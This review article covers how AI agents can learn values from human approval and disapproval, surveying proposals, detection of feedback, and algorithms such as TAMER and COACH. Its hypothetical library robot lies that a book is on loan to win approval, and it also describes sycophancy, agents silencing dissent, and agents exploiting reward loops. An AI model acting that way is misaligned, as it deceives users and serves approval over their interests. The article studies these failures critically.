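# Learning values from social feedback: training AI agents on approval and disapproval

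## What learning values from social feedback means

Learning values from social feedback means that an AI system works out how it ought to behave from the way people react to it. Developers give the system a way to detect approval and disapproval, then train it so that approval makes a behaviour more likely and disapproval makes it less likely. This replaces writing out a full code of conduct. Children learn much of their conduct in roughly this way, and companies already train chatbots partly on human ratings. It remains unsettled whether such a system comes to serve the things people care about or only gets good at getting approval.

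### Terms

A robot that reshelves library books can illustrate the vocabulary. An *agent* is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, as the robot does when it sees a trolley of returned books and wheels it to the right aisle. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose actions, such as waiting when a reader blocks the way. *Reward* is the number that training pushes the policy to increase, and the developers might award one point for every book that reaches its proper shelf. Whether the robot was considerate to a reader is harder to score than how many books it shelved, so the developers may ask people to rate some recorded episodes and then train a second network, a *reward model*, to predict the rating a person would give. If people gave the robot low ratings for blocking a wheelchair, a good reward model will also give a low score for blocking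 a pram.

*Social feedback* is any reaction from a person or another agent that expresses a judgement of the agent's behaviour, such as a star rating or a reader's frown when the agent's trolley squeaks. A *norm* is a pattern of behaviour that a group upholds by approving of compliance and disapproving of violation, such as keeping quiet in a reading room. A *sanction* is an act that rewards or punishes another for its behaviour, as when a librarian sends a loud visitor out. A frown aimed at the offender is both feedback and a mild sanction, but a private note to the developers about the squeak is only feedback because it punishes nobody.

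People may whisper in a library for different reasons. One visitor whispers because the librarian is at her desk and would throw him out if he didn't. This is *compliance*, behaving as others want because of what they may do in response. Another visitor whispers even when she is alone in the building, which is *internalisation*, keeping to a learned standard when no reaction can follow. A newcomer who lowers his voice because he notices everybody whispering shows *conformity*, matching one's behaviour or judgement to that of a group. Someone who watches the reading room only during opening hours cannot tell these reasons apart, and developers who judge an agent by its behaviour under observation have the same problem.

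### Loading values and learning them

Instead of having an agent learn values from feedback, developers could write the values down and build them in. Philosophers call the difficulty of doing this the value-loading problem, and Janhonen (2023), in *Socialisation approach to AI value acquisition*, thinks better lists won't solve it. No list would be complete, and an agent would ignore whatever its developers forgot, even if a person would find the omission obvious. The same consideration also matters more in some cultures and situations than in others. His deeper objection draws on social intuitionism, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral judgements are mostly quick intuitions that people find reasons for afterwards. If the theory is right, the principles developers would write down are partly constructed after the fact, and people's reactions are closer to the judgement itself.

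A legal case shows how a recorded value can become outdated. American law once held that a landowner controlled the air above his land to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision because otherwise every transcontinental flight would expose its operator to countless trespass suits. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) uses the case to argue against theories that treat a preference as a black box, because a system that had stored "ownership extends upwards without limit", and no reason for it, could not have worked out what to give up. The same problem affects written lists of values and agents that have learned only that people dislike trespass, since an agent can tell from disapproval that something is wrong but seldom why.

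The choice between loading values and learning them is a choice about how much to load before learning starts, since even an agent that learns from social feedback needs a built-in sensitivity to disapproval. Janhonen would also build in cooperative dispositions and a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on ending a human life, because a robot strong enough to flip a car cannot be left to learn by trial and error that people object to violence.

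### The AI socialisation proposal

Janhonen names his approach AI socialisation, after the process by which people absorb the norms of the society they grow up in. He divides the engineering into two challenges. The agent must interpret cues from a voice, face or posture to tell whether somebody approves, and its decisions must depend on the level of approval it estimates.

For example, a library robot might push its trolley through the reading room and see several readers scowl. It classifies the scowls as disapproval and attaches a negative weight to what it did in that situation. After enough episodes, it has learned which reactions tend to follow which behaviour and can use this knowledge before acting. Janhonen's aim is to minimise "detected or expected disapproval". *Detected disapproval* is what the agent observes after it has acted, and *expected disapproval* is what it predicts an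 action will provoke. An agent that can only detect disapproval has to provoke it before it can learn from it. Prediction can also guide the agent when nobody is in the room, and Janhonen imagines it answering to an internal audience and perhaps, much later, reasoning beyond convention.

Most of the argument depends on the second challenge. Some people read others accurately without being moved by what they see, and can use that skill to exploit them. An agent that could interpret every expression but didn't care about any of them would be what Janhonen calls an "artificial psychopath". He therefore wants disapproval to act directly on the agent's goals, strongly enough that the concerns the agent infers could override the objectives it has set itself and even those people have given it. This would give a great deal of control to anyone who expresses disapproval. He accepts that a customer-service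 agent and a military peacekeeping robot should tolerate different levels of disapproval, but he offers no method for setting the level.

He also uses "conformity" more broadly than it is used above, since he counts internalisation as part of it. The narrower sense is more useful for judging the proposal, because an agent can match a group perfectly and still stop following the standard once the group has left.

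Janhonen's article is a conceptual argument. He built no agent and ran no experiment, but draws on moral and developmental psychology and on other researchers' work in robotics. The step from children to machines seems to be the weakest part of the argument. Children naturally want to belong, and disapproval affects them through that desire. An agent, as he acknowledges, has only the motives its developers gave it, so the effect of disapproval on children doesn't show that anyone can engineer the same effect in an agent. He also limits his claim to agents that share a social setting with people, and sees no use for it in systems that allocate resources or process data.

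### Two related proposals

Five years earlier, roboticists had reached a similar design from a different starting point. Rolf, Crook and Steil (2018) proposed a "developmental roadmap" for it in *From social interaction to ethical AI*. In the abstract of a seminar with the same title, the speaker explains the reasoning. The maker of an ordinary product can check before sale that it meets ethical requirements, but a machine that keeps learning from its owners changes after sale, so nobody can vet it in the same way. The machine will have to learn for itself which behaviour complies with social and moral norms, and for that it needs to be receptive to feedback.

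The speaker also lowers the target. Much of machine ethics concerns dilemmas on which people themselves disagree, but the speaker would ask instead what behaviour seems socially acceptable. The advantage of this goal is that people's reactions come much closer to being the standard, so an agent has less of a gap between the two to exploit. But a group may accept conduct it shouldn't, and an agent with this target would have no grounds to object.

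Sotala asks what the agent should be trying to learn in the first place. He starts from the distinction between reward and value in reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward. An agent receives reward in the moment, while the value of a state is the future reward the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy. The library robot earns no points for standing beside a full trolley, but that state has a high value because the robot is only a few steps from earning them.

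Sotala suggests that an organism uses concepts to recognise which situations have similar prospects, which it must do to use such values. He points to a DeepMind program that learned to play 49 Atari games. In its internal representation of Space Invaders, some screens that looked different but had similar value were close together, while screens that looked alike but differed in value were far apart. He proposes that human values are concepts that abstract over situations in which a person has received rewards, so that the person comes to value those concepts for their own sake. The brain may store the value partly as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that goes with a concept. Someone who is assaulted on a particular street may later feel fear at the thought of walking there, much as a learning agent passes the value of one state back to the states that lead to it. The feeling also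 changes with context. Rats usually dislike intense salt but start to like it when their bodies lack salt.

An agent built on this theory would learn what a person finds rewarding, map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use that map to rank outcomes. Observing the person's reactions would be one way to build the map. The agent would also ask whether the person, given their values, would approve of being changed to make them easier to satisfy, which an agent concerned only with reactions has no reason to ask. If the person would not approve, the agent must not change them, a safeguard Sotala takes partly from earlier work on approval-directed agents. Sotala acknowledges that the framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions, and he describes his choice to base it on what people like, which the brain handles separately from what they want, as a preliminary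 conjecture.

### Approval as evidence

Later experiments bear on both of Janhonen's challenges, though none tests his proposal as a whole. The results on interpreting norms are encouraging. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. In the study, 555 Americans each rated 50 scenarios for appropriateness from 0 to 9, and language models estimated the average rating for each scenario. GPT-4.5's estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, a smaller error than any participant's. Three later models came closer to the average than at least 96 per cent of participants, even with their estimates rounded to whole numbers like the participants' ratings.

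The comparison favors the models somewhat, because they were instructed to predict the average rating while the participants gave their own opinions. The models also shared some errors. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.73, while people rated it at 6.43, probably because they were thinking of hymns and scripture, as Strimling and colleagues suggest. Even so, the result is evidence against Janhonen's view that a language model without a body can have only superficial social knowledge, at least when the task is to predict a norm. Live feedback is still useful because text that yields a national average won't reveal local norms, such as that the regulars at one library like to chat on Fridays.

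Being moved by feedback is another matter. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, studied Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote. (They too speak of AI socialisation, but mean a change in an agent's behaviour that comes from sustained interaction in an AI-only society.) They cut each agent's posts into consecutive blocks and converted every post into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near each other. Within a block they located the centre of the best-scoring 30 per cent of posts and the centre of the worst-scoring 30 per cent. Then they measured how far the next block had shifted relative to each:

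net progress = (change in distance from the unpopular posts) − (change in distance from the popular posts)

A positive figure means that the agent moved towards what had earned votes. The figures clustered around zero and were almost indistinguishable from those that Li and colleagues obtained after shuffling the votes at random. The measure tracks topic and wording, so it could miss an agent that became more honest about the same subjects in much the same words. Nothing in the study suggests that anyone had trained these agents to treat votes as reward. The results therefore do not refute Janhonen, who holds that sensitivity to social feedback has to be built in, but they do suggest that capable agents will not acquire it simply by being exposed to reactions.

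Suppose developers train a library robot on readers' approval and disapproval. Approval is evidence of what people value, as when a reader smiles because the robot brought the book she wanted. But the training rewards the smile, and the robot can get approval in other ways. Suppose the book is in a distant storeroom and readers frown at the ten-minute wait. If the robot falsely tells them that the book is out on loan, they thank it and leave, so lying reduces the disapproval it can expect. A reward model trained on ratings from readers who never discovered the lie will score the episode well, even though the reader went home without a book that was in the building. In chatbots, the same substitution of approval for what people value appears as sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

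Janhonen notes that an agent could keep disapproval down by avoiding people altogether, or by soliciting praise and silencing dissent. His answer is that such behaviour should go against the agent's own internalised expectations and so register as punishment. But the agent formed those expectations from people's reactions, and the readers who believed the story about the loan saw nothing to disapprove of. The agent might learn from lies that other people caught that it shouldn't lie, or only that it shouldn't get caught. Until somebody checks the store, both lessons fit everything it has observed.

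## Detecting approval and disapproval

An agent must detect people's reactions before it can learn from them. Developers can ask people for ratings, search a user's next message for complaints, listen for an angry voice, fit a robot with touch sensors, or use a camera to record facial expressions. They can also draw conclusions from silence, which is free to collect but highly ambiguous. Ratings are the clearest of these signals and the most expensive to collect.

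### Ratings and buttons

When someone presses a thumbs-down button, they are deliberately judging the agent, and the judgment is clearly negative. To collect such explicit ratings, developers can hire annotators, which Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, consider too costly to scale. They can also interrupt users with a question, which Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, consider disruptive. The agent gets ratings only as often as someone asks for them or volunteers them.

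A rating can still mislead because it combines several judgements into one number. The reward model in *KARMA* (2026) learns from Reddit votes, which reflect humour, relevance, tone and fit to the occasion all at once. A library robot rated two stars out of five may have been rude or slow, or delivered a dull book. People also rate according to what pleases them at that moment, a weakness that comes up again with the thumbs-up data used to train OpenAI's GPT-4o.

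### What users write next

Chatbot users often react to an answer in their next message, by writing "that's wrong" or asking the same question again. Companies that run chatbots already have the logs, so the main work is finding the reactions in them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues searched by hand through 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 language models. They discarded offensive and non-English conversations, and 77 of the remaining 223 contained feedback, 101 cases in all. In 37 cases the user repeated or reworded the request, in 31 the user told the model it was wrong, in 24 the user asked for clarification, and in nine the user praised the model. Praise may be rarer because, unlike a correction, it doesn't help the user get a better answer.

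Estimates of how often users give feedback depend heavily on what counts as feedback. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in just over a hundred conversations. Of these, 34 came from WildChat, a collection of chats from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. The user's second message contained feedback in 30 of them. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, had a language model sort 10,000 follow-up messages from the same collection, and it classed 82 per cent as neutral, 17 per cent as negative and 1 per cent as positive. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap, since Liu and colleagues counted a request for missing detail as negative feedback, while Peng and colleagues looked for an explicit judgement. Such requests can be ambiguous. A reader who asks the library robot "and the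 atlases?" may be unhappy with its first answer or may be making a new request.

Software finds these reactions much less reliably than people do. The language model that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used flagged 134 passages, of which 58 matched the human annotation. Its precision, the share of flags that were right, was 43 per cent. Its recall, the share of real cases it caught, was about 58 per cent. With a different model and prompt, Liu and colleagues got 61 per cent precision and 36 per cent recall. The same prompt reached 100 per cent precision on an easier test, where false alarms were impossible because every message contained feedback.

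Detections this noisy can still help somewhat in training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained a model further on about 8,400 answers that users had praised, and a human annotator preferred its answers to the original model's in 77 per cent of comparisons. Most of that gain seems to have come from training on chats of any kind. When GPT-4 judged the answers, the model trained on praised answers beat the original 78 per cent of the time, and one trained on randomly chosen chats did so 75 per cent of the time.

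Liu and colleagues tried to use the content of the complaints in training. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that had drawn a complaint, either with the complaint in view or from the original question alone, and trained smaller models on each set. On a benchmark of 80 short questions, one of these models scored 6.86 after training on the WildChat rewrites made with the complaints in view and 6.38 after training on those made without them. On a benchmark of longer, more complex requests, training on the rewrites made with the complaints lowered the model's score from 26.0 to 23.4, while training on the others raised it to 28.0. One explanation they offer is that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows clear instructions less closely.

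Praise was scarce, but a worse problem was that many of the low-quality LMSYS prompts that led to it were jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its safety training. The users were encouraging the model to carry on with a harmful task, so an agent trained to seek praise would learn to help them.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that complaints look useless partly because researchers measure their value badly. They had a model plant errors in answers to 500 hard questions, for instance by deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every account instead of only the inactive ones. The same model then tried to improve the answers. It fixed 86.3 per cent of the errors unaided, 89.7 per cent when told only that something was wrong, 92.8 per cent when told what was wrong, and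 95.6 per cent when also told the remedy. So even a bare "no" helped, though an explanation helped more. In the cases where only the version written with feedback had fixed the error, a stronger language model acting as judge preferred that version just 54.6 per cent of the time.

This is good evidence about planted errors but weaker evidence about real complaints, because the researchers counted a real complaint as fixed if the answer addressed it, and only one of the two versions had been written with knowledge of the complaint. Human checkers also agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts on the real cases. And the models were revising answers, which doesn't show that training on complaints would improve later ones. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, did train on users' follow-up messages from WildChat, and they report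 gains on standard benchmarks without losses elsewhere. Their result suggests that the method of training matters as much as the noise in the replies.

### Silence

Most users who get a bad answer don't complain. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a language model label 100,000 WildChat conversations, and it judged that something had gone wrong in 62,557 of them. In 79 per cent of those failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Many of the conversations consisted of a single question and answer, but even among longer ones the figure was 50 per cent. The exact shares are uncertain because they rest on a model's judgements. The paper also reports that most failures of newer models remain invisible, but it tested this on single questions with no reply from the user, so there was little chance of finding visible failures.

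Silence doesn't show whether a user liked an answer. Some developers therefore turn to behaviour such as copying or sharing an answer, which takes users no extra effort. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a copy as depending on both whether the user liked the answer and whether the user was going to react at all. Suppose 80 of 100 users like an answer and one in ten of those copies it. The log shows eight copies, and an agent that treated every missing copy as dislike would count 92 unhappy users instead of 20. Correcting for people who react more often than others raises both statistical and fairness questions, which a later section discusses.

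### Voice and touch

Tone of voice or touch can convey approval without any words that a text detector would recognise. Detecting these signals requires a microphone that is always on, or a sensor-equipped body that people are willing to pat. Variation between owners is a harder problem, because one owner's praise may sound like another's scolding and the robot has no labelled examples from a new owner.

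In *Teaching a pet-robot to understand user feedback through interactive virtual training tasks*, Austermann and Yamada used games to collect examples of how an owner praises and scolds a robot. The robot played on a game board projected onto a screen. The computer tracked the game directly rather than through a camera, so the robot could tell good moves from bad ones, and it deliberately made both. When it played badly, the owner was likely to scold it, so the system treated whatever the owner then said or did as an example of that owner's scolding. The system combined hidden Markov models, which recognise patterns that unfold over time, with a mathematical model of classical conditioning, the process by which Pavlov's dogs came to link a bell with food. After training, it distinguished positive from negative feedback with an average accuracy of 90.33 per cent.

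A library robot would face a harder task. The games made feedback frequent, and the robot only had to classify it as approval or disapproval. In a reading room, it would also have to decide whether a raised voice was meant for it. What it learned might also not carry over to another robot. Austermann, Yamada and colleagues (2010) found in *Users' Interaction with a Pet-Robot and a Humanoid* that people gave commands to the two robots in much the same way but praised and scolded them differently.

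### Faces

People's faces react while they are doing other things, so a camera can collect feedback without anyone having to give it deliberately. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether these reactions reveal how well an agent is doing. The researchers had 17 people watch a simulated taxi on a grid. The taxi earned six points for picking up a passenger, and lost one for hitting a roadblock and five for hitting a parked car. The observers were paid in proportion to the taxi's earnings, so that they would care about the outcome. Software extracted head movements and facial muscle activity from video of the observers. A neural network then learned to predict, from the few moments around an event, which of the three outcomes had occurred. The network received no information about the game itself, so the researchers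 could try it on other tasks.

The observers' faces gave only a faint signal of approval or disapproval. Six of the authors watched recordings in which the objects were disguised and tried to rank the objects by value from the faces alone. Five did better than chance, but only one by a statistically significant margin. The network also beat chance on recordings not used in its training. When it guided a taxi live, with ten new observers, nine of the ten sessions earned more than random driving would, which is a low bar, and seven ended with the agent favouring a set of rewards that leads to the best driving. The researchers then tried the network on people watching a robot arm sort cans from other objects. Its ranking of eight recordings had a correlation of 0.70 with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. But that figure averages over 14 observers, and a robot watched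 by one person would have only that person's face to use.

Facial expressions have also improved an agent's work on a task that has no score. In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) worked with a program that draws sketches. In a pilot with seven people, ratings of a sketch correlated positively with contented faces (0.58) and negatively with frowns of concentration (−0.58). They then recorded 28 people's reactions to 334 sketches and trained a network to steer the program towards sketches that the network predicted people would like. The retrained program drew cats with larger, smiling faces. In a blind comparison, 79 people chose the retrained program's sketches 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times.

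But viewers also smiled at the idea of an AI that draws, or at their own face on the screen, and one smiled broadly at a scribble. Their faces grew sadder as they saw more sketches, so a system that ignored this drift would wrongly attribute the effects of fatigue or boredom to the later drawings. A reaction may also come after the event or in anticipation of it. And a reader who frowns as the library robot passes may be frowning at her book, a problem that did not arise for Cui and colleagues, whose observers had nothing else to look at.

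### How much one flag is worth

Suppose that disapproval occurs in 10 per cent of the library robot's interactions. A detector flags 80 per cent of those cases and 15 per cent of the rest. In 1,000 interactions, the 100 cases of disapproval produce 80 flags, and the other 900 interactions produce 135 false ones. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has appeared, puts the chance that a flag is right at:

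P(disapproval | flag) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.15) = 0.08 / 0.215 ≈ 37%

Most of the detector's flags are false, even though it is usually right, because only one in ten readers disapproves.

Now add a second detector that listens to the reader's voice and has the same error rates. If its errors are independent of the first one's, it flags 64 of the 80 real cases and only about 20 of the 135 false ones. Two flags therefore mean a 76 per cent chance of real disapproval:

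P(disapproval | two flags) = 64 / (64 + 20.25) ≈ 76%

The robot gains this confidence by waiting for two flags before it treats a reaction as disapproval, but it then misses 36 of the 100 cases.

Two detectors are independent if a contented reader who wrongly sets off the camera is no more likely than any other contented reader to set off the microphone. Detectors often aren't independent, because they share causes of error. Suppose the second detector is another camera, and 90 of the 135 false flags come from readers whose faces look stern at rest. The second camera flags all 90 again, along with perhaps three of the other 45. The chance that a reader flagged by both cameras disapproves is then about 41 per cent (64 out of 157), hardly better than with one flag. Adding people doesn't always help either, since something unrelated, such as a fire alarm, may make ten readers scowl at once.

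Language models share blind spots too. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' 2026 experiment, the larger of the two improving models also judged the smaller one's answers. It recognised the corrected answer 87.7 per cent of the time when it could have fixed the error without feedback, but only 72.2 per cent when it would have needed the feedback itself. A similar model is therefore least useful as a second judge in the cases where the first is most likely to be wrong.

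### Calibrating to a person and a culture

A system could mistake a stern resting face for disapproval. Developers can reduce this problem by measuring each expression against the user's own average, as Jaques and colleagues did. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to text. The system scores a user's next message partly by keywords that express sentiment, and it keeps a running baseline for each user. A sharp word from someone who is usually polite can therefore count for more than the same word from someone who often swears.

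Correcting for a person's baseline expression can also hide real disapproval. If the robot's squeaking trolley has annoyed a reader on every visit, her baseline already includes that annoyance, and the correction removes it. Austermann and Yamada's games avoid this problem because the robot records how the same person responds to moves it can already classify as good or bad.

Groups, like individuals, differ in how they show approval and disapproval. Cui and colleagues warn that a system trained on some populations' faces may misread others, and they suggest training on particular users to guard against this. The evidence from chats is also narrow, because Potts and Sudhof used only English conversations and Don-Yehiya and colleagues excluded languages their annotators could not read. A detector built on blunt English complaints might miss a user who shows displeasure by politely changing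 the subject. More varied data may help. When Peng and colleagues compared training sets of equal size, the set with ten times as many users produced the better reward model, though they did not count how many cultures those users came from.

### Disappointment and disapproval

Even a correctly detected frown may not express a moral judgement. The observers in Cui and colleagues' study lost money whenever the taxi crashed, so their faces may have shown only how they felt about their pay, not about reckless driving.

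In chatbots, this confusion can teach a model not to refuse dangerous requests, because disappointed users sometimes complain when it rightly does so. Peng and colleagues found and corrected about 572 such complaints while building a set of some 186,000 examples. When they skipped this step, the share of test cases in which their reward model preferred a proper refusal fell from 90.4 to 28.5 per cent.

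Other complaints are sincere but personal. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. In 2026 they used a language model to sort real complaints, and it classified only 47.9 per cent as ones that should apply to everyone who asked the same question.

The agent needs to know what a person wanted, as well as how they reacted, to distinguish disapproval from disappointment. A reader who is disappointed that a book is out on loan may wear the same expression as one who has just seen the robot push past a child and disapproves. A frown from a bystander who wanted nothing from the robot is better evidence of disapproval, because the bystander has not lost out on anything.

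### The privacy of involuntary expressions

People have much less control over their facial expressions than over whether they press a button, and some expressions last less than half a second. Cui and colleagues obtained participants' consent and explained the study afterwards. They warn that others could use the method without consent, for example by filming people as they watch advertisements or political messages, inferring their beliefs on sensitive subjects, and then making the messages more persuasive.

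Asking for consent can also change the expressions that the camera records. Cui and colleagues told their observers only that their reactions were being recorded for research, to avoid expressions put on for the agent. People who know that a robot learns from their faces may perform for it, and some may try to manipulate it. A notice at the library door would be fairer to readers but would make their expressions less natural.

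Developers could have the robot analyse the video on board and keep only an estimate of approval. That would limit the damage from a leak, but the robot would still infer feelings that library users had not chosen to share, and people who need the library may be unable to avoid the camera.

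## Turning one person's feedback into learning

Even if the library robot correctly detects that a reader disapproves, its developers still have to decide how the reaction should change its behaviour. They can treat feedback as reward, which the robot tries to accumulate, or as information about whether its last action was right. The choice makes little difference if the task is a single action, such as pressing a button, but it matters once a task takes several steps.

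### Praise that adds up

A teacher wants the robot to go to a shelf three steps away. She gives it +1 for each step towards the shelf and −0.5 for each step back, and the episode ends when it arrives. Going straight there earns 3 points. Stepping forward and back for 20 steps earns more:

10 × 1 + 10 × (−0.5) = 5

If nobody ends the episode, the robot can keep collecting half a point every two steps, so a robot that maximises its total never arrives. A *positive reward cycle* is a loop that brings a learner back to where it started with a net gain.

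A time limit helps only partly. A robot that knows it has 20 steps earns the most by pacing back and forth eight times and then going to the shelf, which earns 7 points and takes 19 steps instead of three. Discounting later rewards can also help. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor, written γ, for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, going straight to the shelf is worth 2.71, while stopping one step short and pacing there forever is worth 3.61. Going to the shelf is worth more only if γ is below about 0.82, and a robot that discounts rewards that heavily would be poor at longer tasks.

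The teacher could also change her feedback by rewarding only the arrival, or by penalizing a step back as much as she rewards a step forward. That is easy in a corridor, but in a reading room with dozens of possible routes she would have to check every loop.

A robot that treats her feedback as information doesn't have this problem. It asks which behaviour she is probably trying to teach, and updates its answer by Bayes' rule:

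P(target | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | target) × P(target)

Suppose the robot thinks she wants it to go either to the shelf in front of it or to the door behind it, with equal probability, and expects her to praise a correct step and scold a wrong one nine times in ten. Praise for one step towards the shelf raises the probability of the shelf to 90 per cent. If the robot then steps back and she scolds it, the probability rises to about 99 per cent. Both responses are evidence for the shelf, so the robot has no reason to repeat the loop.

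But this robot would do badly with a teacher who rewards only its arrival, because it would get no information about the earlier steps. A reward maximiser can work backwards from the final reward, as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning. The better design therefore depends on how people teach.

### How people use reward and punishment

In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that researchers in several fields have been disappointed because they treated social feedback as ordinary reward. Psychologists who tried to explain children's upbringing by conditioning mostly moved on to other theories. When computer scientists let people train reward-maximising programs, the programs often unlearned what they had been taught or picked up unintended behaviour. Ho and colleagues argue that this happened because people use reward and punishment to communicate the value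 of an action, meaning how well it leads to things worth having later.

One of its examples is a toddler who climbs onto a chair next to a kitchen counter. His mother scolds him because there is a butcher's knife on the counter, which he sees only as a shiny object. If he takes the scolding as information about value, he can infer that climbing onto the counter and playing with the object are also bad, since the chair matters only because of where it leads. Merely associating the scolding with whatever was nearby would give him just as much reason to avoid the refrigerator.

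This is mainly an argument about how a learner *should* use feedback. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have rarely used reward and punishment to test the mental abilities this requires. Most of their evidence comes from studies of how children imitate. The inference also requires background knowledge. The toddler has to see that the chair leads to the counter, and a robot would similarly need to understand what people are likely to do next.

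There is better evidence about teachers. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked online participants to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. The yard was a grid of nine tiles. In each of 24 trials, a different dog made one move, and the participant responded on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding and praise, to a few treats. The researchers then checked whether a dog could exploit the feedback by going round in circles. For loops through the garden, they used each participant's judgement of whether a dog would put up with the punishments to get the rewards.

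The researchers analysed data from 39 participants, 36 of whom had created at least one positive reward cycle. In the longest loop they examined, a dog walked up the path and back through the garden, gaining a net 1.20 points on average, on a scale where a treat counts as +1 and a shock as −1. The result held when the researchers separated physical from verbal feedback in a repeat experiment with 80 new participants. Half could use only physical rewards and punishments, and the other half only praise and scolding. Cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 participants in the first group and 35 of the 40 in the second.

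An earlier experiment, described in *Social is special*, suggests that people don't correct themselves even when they see a dog exploiting them. Some of the dogs used standard reinforcement learning and backtracked along the path to collect more rewards, and people kept rewarding them. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found a similar attitude to penalties. People expect a punishment that sends a message without leaving the offender worse off to work as well as one that does leave them worse off.

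The case against treating feedback as reward therefore looks strong, at least for people training virtual dogs online. But people who give feedback as information can mean different things by it. In the first dog experiment, 15 participants rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, while another 16 rewarded nearly any move onto the path, including moves away from the house. The second group's praise meant that a move was allowed, so a robot that read it as "this was the best step" would learn the wrong route. This second meaning may be the more natural one in feedback about conduct, since a reader who doesn't object to where the robot is standing hasn't said it's the best place to stand.

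### TAMER: predicting the trainer

An early algorithm built on the informational reading is TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008 and developed further in 2009. The agent learns to predict the feedback its trainer would give for each available action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, set out the 2008 version. It describes each situation by a list of numbers, called features, and gives each feature a weight w. When an action changes the features and the trainer reacts, the agent makes two calculations:

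prediction = sum of (w × change in feature)

w ← w + α × (feedback − prediction) × change in feature

The learning rate α sets how far one reaction moves the weight. Suppose the only feature is how close the robot stands to a reader, its weight starts at 0 and α is 0.5. The robot moves one unit closer and the reader scolds it, which counts as −1. The robot predicted 0, so the error is −1 and the weight falls to −0.5. If the same thing happens again, the error is only −0.5 and the weight falls to −0.75. With more repetitions, the prediction approaches −1 and the robot learns to prefer moves that keep its distance. If the reader gives no feedback, the weight doesn't change.

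In the corridor, TAMER learns to predict +1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back, so it always steps forward and reaches the shelf. It avoids the cycle because it doesn't add up future feedback, on the assumption that the trainer has already taken the future into account. TAMER fails when that assumption is false. Shah and colleagues tested it in a simulated grid where feedback reflected only the immediate reward of each move. It performed poorly, while Q-learning, a standard method that estimates long-term value, did well.

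TAMER also assumes that the trainer's feedback for an action stays much the same however the agent has been behaving. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found a case in which this assumption made praise counterproductive. They trained a small wheeled robot to stay put whenever it saw a ball by rewarding it many times in quick succession. The rewards were added together, so the robot learned to predict a large reward for staying. Next they taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder alone. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed, but after they gave it a single reward for staying, it drove off. That reward was smaller than the robot had predicted, so its prediction for staying fell below its prediction for moving.

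### COACH: praise relative to recent behaviour

The same paper tested the assumption directly. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same passable route, but whether its first step drew praise or blame depended on the dog's earlier behavior. On a scale from −50 to 50, feedback for that step averaged 9.8 if the dog had behaved badly, −18.3 if it had behaved passably, and −10.8 if it had behaved well.

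MacGlashan and colleagues therefore model feedback as the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it is than the agent's usual behaviour in that situation:

advantage of an action = value of that action − average value of what the agent usually does there

Suppose the library robot meets a wheelchair user in a narrow aisle. Ramming the chair is worth 0, squeezing past is worth 4 and waiting is worth 10. If the robot nearly always rams, squeezing past has an advantage of about +4 and gets praise. Once the robot nearly always waits, squeezing past has an advantage of about −6 and gets a rebuke. Waiting then has an advantage of about 0, so the praise for it fades. In this model, praise means the robot has improved, so a developer who treated all praise as a sign of good conduct would record squeezing past as acceptable.

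Their algorithm is called COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. An actor-critic method has one part that chooses actions and another that judges whether they turned out better than expected, and in COACH the person does the judging. The agent's policy gives each action a probability that depends on adjustable parameters θ, and each reaction changes them directly:

change in θ = α × feedback × (gradient of the action's probability ÷ the action's probability)

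The gradient is the direction that θ must move in to make the action more likely. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction, and negative feedback moves it the opposite way. Suppose the robot is equally likely to wait or to squeeze past, its policy keeps one preference score for each action, and α is 1. A single +1 for waiting raises the probability of waiting from 50 to 73 per cent. If the trainer gives no feedback, θ doesn't change, so the trainer can stop praising a habit without weakening it. A small reward for staying near the ball can only make staying more likely.

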